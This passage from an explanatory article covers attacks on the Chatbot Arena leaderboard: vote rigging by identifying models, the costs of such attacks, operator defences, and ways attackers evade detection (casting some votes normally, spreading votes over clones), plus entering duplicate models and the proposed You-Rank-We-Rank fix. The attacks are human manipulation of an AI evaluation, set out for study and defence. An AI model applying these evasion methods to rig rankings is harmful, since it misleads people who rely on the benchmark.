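The number of conversations is much higher because the website chooses the models at random, and the target appears only occasionally.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to also use conversations in which the target model does not appear. Since every vote affects all the scores, their simulated attacker identifies both models each time and picks the vote that helps the target most. With 20,000 votes and perfect identification, this raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. It also worked, though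 less well, when the target never appeared. In a more realistic test with 25 models and imperfect identification, the better version of the attack still gained an average of five places.

Both teams ran their attacks on copies of old data, not on the live ranking, and both warned the operators in 2024. When Huang and colleagues did their study, the operators knew of no attempt to rig the ranking this way.

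### Making votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues worked with the operators on defences. The website already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for unusual voters. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed a model's name. In January 2025, the operators were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots.

Huang and colleagues estimate that, without such defences, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the target. Limits on each account make the attacker buy more accounts. If an account costs $1 and can hold 100 conversations before the website blocks it, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts and add $2,060 to the cost. If each account needed a World ID, bought at the previously alleged price of $30, the total would be about $62,000. That would deter a hobbyist but might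 not deter a company selling a model.

Rejecting repeated questions could make the attack far more expensive. The recognition program works best on questions it was trained for, and Huang and colleagues estimated that preparing a new one costs about $2.20. At that price, 206,000 conversations would cost roughly $450,000. The defence is weakest against the target model's maker, who has the strongest motive to attack and could avoid most of this cost by recording everything the model writes and looking up each answer.

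The website can also compare each user's votes with those of ordinary users. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not an attacker who followed the public ranking in those cases. Huang and colleagues responded by publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out, but larger alterations also make the ranking less accurate for honest readers. Min and colleagues found that when their attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally, the detection rate dropped to 20% and the target kept more than 85% of its gain. These checks all need a certain number of votes from one account, so an attacker can weaken them by spreading its votes over more clones.

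Min and colleagues therefore tried a filter that discards surprising votes, whichever account cast them. At its strictest, it threw out every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. Their attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes for the expected loser, which are often the most informative.

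### Entering the same model several times

A company can improve its chance of having the top-ranked model by entering several copies of it, even if every vote is honest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this strategy. If two companies each enter one model and the models are equally good, each company has a 50% chance of coming first. If one company enters four copies instead, it owns four of the five equally good entries, and its chance rises to 80%. Each copy is rated on its own random set of votes, so each has a separate chance of coming first.

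Extra copies are useful only because votes are limited, which lets luck affect the rankings. The models are close enough for luck to matter. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the top model beat the one in twentieth place only 58% of the time. If the gaps between neighbouring models are equal, each is about 0.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the typical error of 0.5 points in a win rate based on 10,000 votes. Hays and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers entered identical models and one ranked several places above the other, although the published margins of error overlapped. In their own simulations, based on Arena's data, some models rose substantially after their makers entered one or a few copies.

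Hays and colleagues proposed a remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies and ranks A above B. If A scores 1,480 and B gets lucky with 1,500, both receive 1,480. Entering B therefore can't raise the company's best score above what A earned. Hays and colleagues proved that any remaining advantage from copies is at most proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. Four times as many votes would halve that limit.

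The rule also makes the ranking more accurate if companies know which of their models are better. But the rule only works if Arena knows which models belong to the same company, and a company could enter a copy through a partner. Two companies that each slightly modified the same free model would also still be counted separately.

In March 2026, You-Rank-We-Rank was only a proposal, and Arena still ordered models directly by their estimated scores, without allowing ties. Arena also published margins of error, which are more informative than the ranks. If two models' margins overlap widely, a reader has little reason to prefer the higher-ranked one, whether it ranks higher because of merit, luck or clones.
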